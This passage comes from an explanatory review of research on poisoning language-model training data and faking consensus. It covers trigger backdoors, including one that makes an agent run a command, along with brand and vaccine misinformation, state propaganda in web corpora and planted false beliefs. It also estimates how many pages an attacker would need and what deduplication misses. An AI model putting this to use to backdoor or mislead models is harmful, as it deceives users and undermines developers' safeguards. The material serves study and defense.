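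One likely reason for this is that these tests cover all of medicine, whereas the planted text concerned only a few subjects. If five of the 1,273 English test questions in MedQA, one of these tests, dealt with vaccines and poisoning made a model answer all five wrongly, its score would fall by at most 0.4 percentage points, which is easy to dismiss as chance. Another likely reason is that the tests mostly ask a model to choose among given answers. A model can assign the highest probability to the correct option and still make a false statement when it writes a passage. General tests did not reveal the agent backdoor either. Poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on them, and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

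### The doses compared

The table lists the smallest dose at which each team reported an effect. For jailbreaking, it gives the only dose Zhang and colleagues tried.

| Study | Attack | Dose | Weights | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | 600 million to 13 billion | No test |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.001% | 604 million to 7 billion | Persisted |
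| Zhang and colleagues | Repeating the prompt after a trigger | 0.1% | 604 million to 7 billion | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unsafe answers after a trigger | 0.1% | 604 million to 7 billion | Did not persist |
| Zhang and colleagues | Preference for a product or false fact | 0.1%, spread over 100 comparisons | 604 million to 7 billion | Persisted |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a brand | 0.001% | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 2.3 of 11.2 points left in the largest model |
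| Alber and colleagues | Vaccine misinformation | 0.001%, or 2,000 articles | 1.3 billion and 4 billion | No test |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a command after a trigger | 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents | 4 billion | 1.4% of requests, in one run |

The effects in the table vary in severity, and a low dose can correspond to a very weak effect. A model that writes gibberish after almost every trigger is thoroughly compromised, but a user might never get a noticeably different answer from one that favors Citroën slightly more often than before.

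### Pages in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens

The conversion formula turns these rates into page counts for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, which is somewhat larger than Dolma 3. The calculation uses 1,400 tokens per page, the average for web pages in Dolma 3.

| Poison rate | Planted tokens | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 billion | 7.1 million |
| 0.01% | 1 billion | 710,000 |
| 0.001% | 100 million | 71,000 |
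| 0.0005% | 50 million | 36,000 |

These are pages in the finished corpus. An attacker would have to publish more, and how many more depends on the inclusion probability. If one in ten planted pages were included, a rate of 0.001% would require 710,000 published pages.

If the pages are shorter, an attacker also needs more of them. The vaccine articles averaged about 500 tokens, so the same rate would take 200,000 of them. In a passage quoted by Kowatek, Alber and colleagues estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion weights that trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles and cost less than $100 to generate. At that price, 200,000 articles would cost less than $500. Publishing them where a crawler collects them would be harder. Under Common Crawl's 2022 limit for unknown domains, getting 200,000 pages into the archive in one month would take at least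 200 such domains.

These estimates all assume that the effect depends on the rate. If it depended on the number of documents instead, 2,000 vaccine articles would be enough in a corpus of any size. The brand experiment used the equivalent of even fewer pages. About 520,000 planted tokens, or 370 average web pages, moved a base model's preferences by 11 points, although only 2.3 points remained after post-training.

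The number of pages needed to fake a consensus could therefore be anywhere from a few hundred to several million. The low end is more plausible for an invented subject or a comparison that few pages make, and the high end for a claim that a large body of genuine literature contradicts. An experiment could narrow the range by keeping the planted text constant and varying the amount of genuine text on the same subject. The studies in the table varied the amount of planted text, the model size or the total amount of training text, but none separately varied the amount of genuine text on the subject.

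## Coordinated text already found in training data

Governments have for years published coordinated text on a much larger scale than researchers planted in the dose experiments, and some of it is already in training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for its effects in six linked studies, most of them about China. They argue that state control of the media already shapes what chatbots say, although they think this influence has so far been unintentional.

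### Scripted news in CulturaX

China's central government writes scripts for news articles and directs newspapers to publish them. Waight and colleagues used 530,694 such articles, published in party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of President Xi Jinping. The scripted articles resemble fake consensus pages in that readers find the same message in many newspapers and cannot see that it has a single source.

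The team searched for this wording in CulturaX, a public corpus that was made from Common Crawl and includes 189 million Chinese documents. They counted a document as a match if its five-word runs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with those of a state article. At that threshold, two texts of equal length share about a fifth of their runs. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One saw signs of copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

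About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Between 3.3% and 24% of documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most shared passages with a state article rather than reprinting it, often because one page collected several unrelated items. Deduplication of whole pages would miss such partial copying. Two pages of equal length that share a fifth of their runs of words have a Jaccard similarity of 0.11, the measure MinHash estimates, and FineWeb's settings would match such a pair about three times in ten million.

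### Phrases that commercial models could complete

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the team looked for traces of the state articles in the models' output. They picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of the articles, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it closely reproduced the rest. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. The models completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX no more often than these.

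A model might complete a stock phrase only because the ending is easy to guess. Waight and colleagues estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the comparison phrases, which makes this explanation less likely. The models had probably trained on the state's wording, but the test cannot show whether this changed their answers about China.

### Further training on scripted news

To find out whether such text can change a model's answers, the team gave extra pretraining to Llama 2, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They used the version with 13 billion weights and trained it separately on three sets of 64,000 Chinese documents:

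- scripted news articles,
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers on similar subjects and from the same years, and
- web pages from CulturaX that did not match the state articles.

The researchers then trained every version on the same English examples of instructions and answers. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had received only the English examples. If the extra documents had made no difference, each version would have given the more favourable answer about half the time.

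After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in nearly 80% of comparisons. All three sets of documents moved the model in this direction, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. When the team asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said it was. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy, while the model trained on ordinary web pages still called it autocratic.

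Only this study, of the six, changed the training data and measured the result, so it provides the causal evidence. The models differed only in the extra documents they were trained on, and the comparison with ordinary Chinese pages shows that training on Chinese text in general doesn't account for the whole shift. The nearly 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

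One of the referees for Nature objected that the experiment did not resemble the training of a commercial model, which mixes propaganda with neutral and critical text. A model would have to train on about 390,000 documents from the Chinese part of CulturaX to encounter 6,400 that match state media, whereas the experiment used 6,400 scripted articles in a row. The articles also came late in training, and models tend to retain recent text better than earlier text. Llama 2's training data contained little other Chinese text to offset them.

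Waight and colleagues replied that the dilution is much weaker on political subjects. Where 24% of documents match, a model trains on only about three others for each matching one. They still describe the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely it imitates commercial training. The experiment may also understate the effect if the number of matching documents matters more than their share, because CulturaX contains almost 500 times as many as the 6,400 that shifted Llama 2.

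### The same questions in different languages

Models tend to draw more on Chinese training text when a user writes in Chinese. If state media influences commercial models, their answers about Chinese politics should therefore be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each had come from. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, close to chance, for questions that were not about China.

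The team then used language models as judges to test more systems. Chinese answers about China were more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. With some models, answers about Russia and North Korea also tended to be more favourable in Chinese. The team found the same pattern in a further audit, which used questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

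These audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they don't show why. Ordinary Chinese writers may also describe their government more favourably than English writers do, and a company's post-training may work less well in Chinese. If training data is the main cause, the result suggests that scale and post-training can't be relied on to remove planted preferences, because all these models had already been post-trained and the bias was stronger in each company's larger model.

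The last study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The team asked four commercial models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government. The pattern largely held when the team compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English, and it was specific to questions about the country itself.

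This comparison is correlational. Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, including how much people write online and what they dare to publish. Questions about individual leaders also showed much smaller differences. Waight and colleagues say that no single study is decisive, but that media control best explains all six. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, and on a companion website they repeated the phrase test and parts of the audits with newer models.

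### The Pravda network

The Pravda network publishes pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, and several research groups suspect that its operators are trying to influence chatbots. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network has about 150 sites, which only republish articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

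Few people read the articles. The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, suggested that the articles might be meant for machines and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, which members of the group wrote for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, refers only to a "potential intent". DFRLab now considers the intent almost certain.

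There is little public evidence of intent. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, telling Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The remark shows that the idea was circulating, but not that the people who run the network share it. They may also have a financial motive, since a contractor can point to millions of articles when asking for more money, whether or not anyone reads them.

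### Propaganda that Llama 3.1 could reproduce

In an April 2026 audit, DFRLab examined whether propaganda had reached Common Crawl and whether a model had memorised it. The researchers gave the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 the opening sentence of an archived article and checked whether the model continued with the original text.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by Llama 3.1 |
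|---|---|---|
| Article on alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine, from the Russian state broadcaster RT | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| A site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages by the end of 2023 | No |
| News articles from Glassbridge, the network of Chinese PR firms | Pages without article text | No |
| Press release for a Chinese state documentary on the Iraq War | Text archived | Almost word for word |
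| English-language Pravda site | 37 pages in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Most pages too recent to test |

The Pravda site is easy to crawl, and its robots.txt file directs crawlers to a sitemap of its pages. Glassbridge's articles are harder to crawl because they load only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript.

The Doppelgänger results show that thousands of archived pages can leave no measurable trace in a model. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or it may have trained Llama 3.1 on each page once or twice without the model memorising it, because models mostly memorise text that is repeated in their training data. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a model can learn the general message of many articles without being able to reproduce any of them.

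A base model that receives the first sentence of an RT article and continues in RT's words is doing what it was pretrained to do, which is to continue text. The test does not show whether the model would make the same claims in other contexts, such as when a user asks a chatbot built on it about biological laboratories.

### Whether the Pravda pages will skew answers

DFRLab writes that the archived Pravda articles "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It could not test this prediction because Llama 3.1's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Olmo 3's open corpus would not help much either, because its archives stop at the end of 2024, when Common Crawl had only just begun to collect many pages from the English site.

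At 1,400 tokens each, 40,000 pages contain 56 million tokens, or about 0.0006% of a corpus of 10 trillion, which is a low but not negligible share. Curation would probably reduce the Pravda pages' share further by removing some of them, especially reposts with unchanged wording. In the experiments with rival brands, the lowest rate Graf and colleagues tried was 0.001%, and in their largest model most of the effect disappeared after post-training. DFRLab also supports its warning with the 250-document result, but that result concerns a backdoor, not what a model says in ordinary use.

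Newspapers around the world have written at length about the war in Ukraine, so 40,000 pages spread over many subjects would add little to that coverage. Such pages could matter more for a story that nobody else has covered. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its phrasing and publishes in a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. English meets neither language condition, but some of the network's other languages come closer, and DFRLab expects a clearer effect outside English.

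The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than DFRLab's. Some Pravda articles could plausibly end up in the training data of future models and affect answers on obscure stories, especially in smaller languages, but nobody has shown that they have. To test the claim, a developer could train two models on archives from 2025 onwards, one with the Pravda pages and one without.

### NewsGuard's audit and the gaps in search results

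Most public concern about the network comes from an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They tested 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. According to United24 Media, they asked each chatbot about each story in three ways: innocently, with a leading question, and as someone trying to produce disinformation would, for a total of 450 answers. The Decoder reports that the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of the answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%.

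Researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern reached a very different figure a month later. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, with four separate runs of each chatbot in each country. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

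| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Very specific claims found on Pravda sites | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Even the specific questions rarely led to a Pravda citation. The appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists none for NewsGuard's question about whether Ukraine's President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social.

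Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject finds mainly unreliable pages. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They also point out that the network republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, which is an ineffective way to target data voids.

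The two audits' results differ partly because they used different prompts. Asking a chatbot to write a false article produces more false answers than asking it whether a claim is true. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The Decoder's figures list debunked claims separately, so any such confusion must be in how NewsGuard sorted individual answers. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, because it launched a service to protect language models from foreign influence operations when it released the audit.

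The lower figure is a better guide to what an ordinary user would see, although it rests on 13 questions and a single day of testing. The remaining answers may still have been harmful. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without using it to support a false claim, only one said explicitly that the site spread disinformation. About a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

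The evidence for data voids doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation. Planted text has the most influence where it has the least competition, in both search results and training data, so a successful campaign would also show up mainly on obscure subjects. A propagandist can exploit an existing gap or create one by inventing a story. Lawfare argues that both accidental and deliberate contamination occur. *Talking points*, a later investigation by Maristany de las Casas (2025) for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, also describes LLM grooming as an attempt to target data voids.

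Neither audit shows that Pravda articles have changed a model's weights. The chatbots could search the web, so a citation of a Pravda site suggests that the chatbot retrieved the page. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim did so with a Pravda link. The other 17 could have been based on other websites or training data, or made up by the model. Repeating the questions with search turned off would have narrowed down the possible sources.

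### Marketers and activists

Companies have commercial reasons to place text in training data, and some of their text is already there. DFRLab found that Llama 3.1 could supply the phone number and web address of companies named in press releases from PR firms linked to Glassbridge. Those details were presumably accurate, but a seller could plant a flattering claim the same way. Anti-AI activists, such as those who run Poison Fountain and mazes like Nepenthes, have mostly aimed to waste crawlers' time or make models worse, and some say so openly. Text full of random errors can degrade a model, but it would not fake a consensus, because that requires many pages making the same false claim.

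### When the text claims the authority of science

A government that controls the press can raise its share of the writing on a subject by adding its own text and suppressing opposing text, but someone who fakes a scientific consensus can only add text. The journal articles, textbooks and health advice that contradict the fake consensus stay online, and much of it is in English, the language with the most training data.

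Fake science may pass curation more easily, because quality classifiers would probably score a page written like a textbook higher than a reposted news item. A planted scientific claim could also stay useful to an attacker for longer, since people ask about vaccines every year but most lose interest in a political story within weeks. Chatbots need to search the web for recent news, but they can answer many medical questions from what they learned in training, so the content of the training data matters more for those questions.

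The Chinese results also come from measuring whether an answer was favourable to a government, which often depends on emphasis and tone (Waight and colleagues). A fake consensus has to make a model assert something false, and a shift in tone is weak evidence that it would.

Their only test on a medical subject used official vaccine schedules from 59 countries. Health authorities publish these schedules in their national languages, and other sites copy them widely. The team asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, at what age in months a child should get a given dose. All three models gave the American schedule most often, in 65% to 78% of their answers.

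The team then looked at the 487 doses for which a country's schedule differed from the American one. They estimated that GPT-4o would give the country's own schedule 8% of the time if 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and 16.8% if 98% did. National health authorities seem to have some influence on answers in their own languages, but GPT-4o usually gave the American schedule despite accurate official text. A forger who contradicted established medical advice would probably face the same obstacle, even in a small language.

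## Whether a planted claim becomes a belief

Llama 3.1 could continue a Russian state broadcaster's article almost word for word, but this doesn't show that its answers to users would present the article's claims as true. Planted text can affect a model's behaviour in several ways, and most poisoning experiments measure only the simplest one.

### Four things a model may do with a claim

Suppose that many pages in a corpus claim that cakes bake best at 450°F (232°C), although the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C). A model trained on these pages may do any of the following:

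1. Complete the sentence. It receives the opening words of such a page and continues with "450°F".
2. Answer a direct question. A user asks how hot the oven should be, and it replies 450°F.
3. Use the claim in reasoning. A user asks for software to control an oven, and it sets the temperature for cakes to 450°F.
4. Keep the claim when challenged. A user objects, and it defends 450°F.

Researchers say a model believes a claim when it consistently behaves in these ways. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses "believe" to mean only that a model behaves as if it believed the fact. This definition does not assume that the model is conscious or that it stores a single opinion on each subject. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that language models have belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, so a model can pass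 one test of belief and fail another.

The experiments on dose mostly tested the first two behaviours. Alber and colleagues had models complete passages about vaccines, while Zhang and Graf and their colleagues compared the probabilities of rival answers or sentences.

### Repeating false answers to simple questions

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, also define belief as a preference between two answers. For a question x with a correct answer y⁺ and a false one y⁻, they calculate:

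ΔLL = ln p(y⁺ | x) − ln p(y⁻ | x)

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 as the capital of France and "Marseille" 0.1, the difference between their log probabilities is ln 6, or about 1.8. If further training changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.5, the difference falls to about −0.9, and the team would count the belief as flipped.

They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, open models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, only on texts about 52 simple facts. The texts imitated encyclopedias, news, forums, social media and academic writing. Some stated the fact correctly, and others gave a plausible false version, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal or that hockey players hit a ball.

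When 10% of these texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more they gave it over 55% of the time, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which contradicts the result at 50%. The share of false answers was always smaller than the share of false texts, presumably because the models had already learned most of the correct answers.

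The false answers replaced correct ones, and the models did not become noticeably less decisive. The share of answers that matched neither option stayed at roughly 25% to 35%. Individual beliefs tended to flip suddenly after long periods without change.

The effect was weaker when the team asked the same questions in Russian. The models gave fewer correct answers than before, but more of their errors were ambiguous replies that did not match the planted answer.

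Some other results are odd. Familiar, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although the familiar facts presumably had more support in the original training data. Scores on a test of common sense fell sharply, while scores on two tests of truthfulness and alignment changed little. The largest model improved at formal logic, with an effect size of 14.3 at the lowest dose, but the 3-billion-weight model did not. An effect size divides the change by the spread between measurements, so a value this large may come from a very small spread. Models trained only on correct answers had a smaller drop in common sense and did not improve at logic.

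The models' explanations suggest that the training also did general damage. Early in training, a model could defend a false answer coherently, for example by explaining that helium has four protons. After about a thousand steps it still gave the false answer, but its explanations had turned into fragments and repetition. Churina and colleagues interpret this as evidence that poisoning rewrites a model's internal knowledge, but training on only 52 facts may instead have gradually eroded the model's ability to write about anything else. Either way, the final models could not use the false claim in an argument.

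### False answers that models seldom act on

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) uses a guessing game to test whether a model that gives a false answer also acts on it. The researchers trained eight models on statements that named the wrong capital for a country, such as Berlin for France, with 1,000 statements for each. As a control, they trained otherwise identical models on true statements.

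In the game, a program has to find the capital among eight city cards. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, then picks the card that best fits the answers. Each question names four of the cities and asks whether the capital is one of them. The program follows a fixed rule, so its choice depends only on the model's answers.

In direct comparisons of the two capitals, the poisoned models preferred the false one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. But in the game, the false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models. Part of this gap comes from the rule, which can correct one wrong answer in seven, though the gap was already visible in single answers. On questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest poisoned model favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for the control models.

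Conversely, some models still preferred the true capital in the direct test but chose the false one more often in the game. With 500 statements per country, the smallest model changed from the true capital to the false one on 63 boards, and 26 of those involved facts for which it still preferred the true capital in the direct test. A developer who checks for poisoning with direct questions could therefore overestimate the damage in one case and miss it in another.

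Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for various fire-related offences, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on 256,000 tokens, 1.76% of which came from 100 passages of these posts, and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

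The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure of 183. In a further experiment, the passages gave the correct figure of 24 but kept the words "arrests for arson", and 58.3% of answers still made false statements about arrests. The models had learned the story about arrests separately from the number. Fake consensus pages might similarly teach a model that experts distrust a vaccine, even if the model retained none of the invented studies or percentages.

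### Training on documents that assume a false fact

Fake consensus pages would be more varied than statements about capitals, and they would surround their claim with invented evidence. The closest laboratory equivalent is synthetic document finetuning, which further trains a finished model on thousands of machine-written documents written as if a false claim were true. Safety researchers use it to create test models with known false beliefs.

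In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 24 false claims, usually in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. For each claim, a language model described in detail a world where the claim was true, then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, averaging about 500 tokens each. The team trained a separate copy of Llama on each set of documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

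They then tested whether each copy used its planted claim in reasoning. The copy trained on the false baking temperature had to write software for a smart oven, discuss safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. To test whether the copies would keep asserting the claims when challenged, the team told each copy that it had just learned something false and should rely on common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model dispute the claim with it over four turns.

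| Kind of claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Used in reasoning and kept under challenge |
| Plausible event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Used in reasoning and kept under challenge |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly used and kept |
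| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Used less often and fragile under challenge |

The model that had learned the false law of gravity applied it to physics problems. But when the team asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. By the definition above, the model believed the claim in the first setting but not in the second.

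The team had a reasoning model write up to 1,200 tokens of critical analysis before it answered, but this did not help it reject the planted claims, and it seldom changed its position while writing it. Across models with 1 to 72 billion weights, the implanted beliefs were about as strong in the larger models as in the smaller ones, or stronger.

The team also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity. It classified most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods, detected most of them, but it missed every claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. The team notes that detecting a claim this way does not prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may have picked up some other peculiarity of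 the synthetic documents.

These beliefs went much deeper than those about capitals, and the variety of the documents is a likely reason. When Slocum and colleagues varied only the diversity of 40,000 documents, direct answers hardly changed, but more diverse documents made the models much better at using the claim in reasoning. The effect in the capitals experiment could have been shallow because the statements were short and because the claim that Berlin is the capital of France contradicts very familiar knowledge.

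The invented experts in such documents seem to matter less. When the team replaced every fictional person and institution with a famous one, or removed them all, the models accepted the claim about equally often. A forger would therefore gain little in this setting from using real names instead of invented ones.

Models also treat claims learned in training differently from claims in a prompt, such as those in retrieved web pages. Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in the instructions of a model with 8 billion weights. When its answers went along with a fact, they almost always included where the fact had come from. Models trained on the same facts presented them as their own knowledge and were more likely to keep them when a user said authoritative sources disagreed.

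### Claims that contradict other knowledge

The false law of gravity is harder to plant than the claim that a golfer changed tours, because hardly anything else depends on the golfer's move, while many other facts depend on how gravity works. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, which makes the length of a planet's year proportional to its distance from the Sun raised to the power of 1.5. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year lasts 5.2^1.5, or about 12, Earth years. Under an inverse cube law, the year would be proportional to the square of the distance, and Jupiter's would last about 27 Earth years. Every text that gives the correct figure contradicts the false law, and so do many texts about moons, satellites and tides. A model that accepted the law consistently would have to change its answers on all of these subjects.

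A claim's plausibility to a model before training predicts fairly well whether it will become a belief. Slocum and colleagues gave the original Llama multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it assigned to the false options. These probabilities explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. Direct ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted the outcome less well.

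Related knowledge also seems to protect true beliefs. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) selected 995 questions that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When misleading context was added, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8%. Evidently, a model can give the same answer every time and still change it when the context is misleading.

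The team then tested several models on about eight facts related to each question. In one test, a Qwen2.5 model's accuracy fell by 16.0 percentage points on the questions where it did best on the related facts, compared with 25.7 points where it did worst. Three other models showed similar differences. This is a correlation, and well-known subjects may have both more related facts and more direct support. But Xu and colleagues also trained models to keep their answers stable across contexts, which made newly learned facts about 30% less brittle than other training methods did.

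These results suggest that the claim that a common vaccine causes a disease would be harder to plant than an invented condition such as bixonimania. The vaccine claim conflicts with a large body of knowledge about trials, biology and disease rates, while the invented condition conflicts with very little. A forger who makes up causes, symptoms and treatments for the condition also supplies related facts that would support it.

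### When the text itself says that it is false

Osmanovic Thunström's papers on bixonimania stated that they were made up. A human reader who notices such a warning will disregard the rest, but training on the papers may still lead a model to treat their claims as true.

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document saying that the text was meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a list of the false claims. Both warnings weakened the models' belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. The models could recognise the problem, because when the team asked whether the documents were trustworthy, they answered no and pointed to the warning.

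One explanation is that the warning does not change which words come next on the page, so training still rewards the model for predicting the false claim, whether or not the model also represents it as untrue.

The team found one method that prevented the belief from forming. They trained the model on conversations whose instructions said that the facts were false and that the model must pretend otherwise. Without those instructions, it no longer made the claims. They suggest that the model had learned to play a role, which it kept separate from its ordinary answers. Putting the same instructions at the top of ordinary documents worked less well.

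Debunking articles may protect a model better than a disclaimer on the original page, although none of these studies compared the two directly. A news report that exposes a hoax gives the true account throughout, whereas the labelled documents supported the false claim in every paragraph after the first. In the bushfire experiment, a model trained on corrected versions of the posts mentioned arson arrests in only 3 of 36 answers.

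### Concentrated training and diluted pages

One objection is that these experiments don't resemble an attack through the web. Churina and colleagues trained on a corpus that contained only their test facts. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, half of the documents supported the false claim. The 40,000 documents for one claim contain about 20 million tokens, which would be 0.0002% of a corpus of 10 trillion. The planted share in the experiments was about 250,000 times as high.

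The timing also favoured the experimenters. They started from models that had already finished pretraining, some of which also worked as assistants, and tested them straight after planting the claims. A web attacker's pages would be scattered through pretraining, and the model would still have to train on trillions of other tokens and go through all of post-training.

Concentrated training also has side effects that diluted pages might not have. Models trained only on synthetic documents brought up the planted subject in answers to barely related questions, and mixing in ordinary web text reduced this. Sutradhar and Roger found that training on a single false fact made a model worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a mineral called orrenite. Tian and Rizoiu measured a drop of 4.4 percentage points in general knowledge after training on false capitals, but training on true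 capitals caused a drop nearly as large, so some apparent effects of false beliefs are effects of narrow training.

The objection is weaker if the number of documents matters more than their share of the training data, as it did for backdoors. Beliefs usually began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents, and the archive holds about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site alone. The bushfire passages contained only about 4,500 tokens, but they were concentrated in a very short training run.

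Later text does not always erase a false claim either. After the capitals experiment, Tian and Rizoiu continued to train some of the poisoned models on text that did not mention the countries concerned. The number of prompts that produced a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored the correct answers. Much of the text that follows a planted page in pretraining is about something else, so whether the claim persists depends on how much of that text contradicts it.

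Corrective training may not fully restore what a model knew. After such training, models that had learned false capitals in place of the true ones gave the correct capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but they won the guessing game only 10.8% of the time, slightly less than chance. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they would on the web, corrected models still won 82.7% of games.

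The tests of reasoning and resistance to challenge all used models that had concentrated training on the planted claims, while the experiments that diluted planted text in pretraining tested mainly completions and simple preferences. A combined experiment would mix synthetic documents into a full pretraining run at a rate such as 0.001%, post-train the model and then apply the tests of reasoning and debate. It would need at least two claims, one about an invented subject and one that a large honest literature contradicts, because existing results suggest that the outcomes for the two would be very different.

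## Why a model cannot check who is speaking

A reader with a search engine could discover in minutes that neither the lead author of the first bixonimania paper nor his university exists. A language model in pretraining cannot look anything up, so a fake expert might be expected to work on it as well as a real one. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training text usually arrives without verified provenance, meaning a trustworthy record of who published it, where and when.
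2. The words "Professor X of Y says" are part of the text, and the model learns to predict them like any other words.
3. The training objective does not reward a model for checking them.
4. A model can therefore estimate how reliable a text is only from the text's own features and from how well it fits the rest of the corpus.

Each premise is close to true but needs some qualification. The conclusion leaves open how good such an estimate can be.

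### What a corpus records about its sources

Common Crawl stores the address of each page and the time of the crawler's visit. Developers use the addresses to filter out blocklisted sites, but usually train the model on the extracted text alone. Unless the text names its source, the model gets no sign of whether a claim about kidneys came from a hospital's website or from a domain registered last month.

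Including the address would only partly solve the problem. An address on a university's domain is fair evidence that the university hosts the page, but whoever runs a site on an unknown domain also writes its bylines, job titles and references, so the address is no evidence about the professor quoted there.

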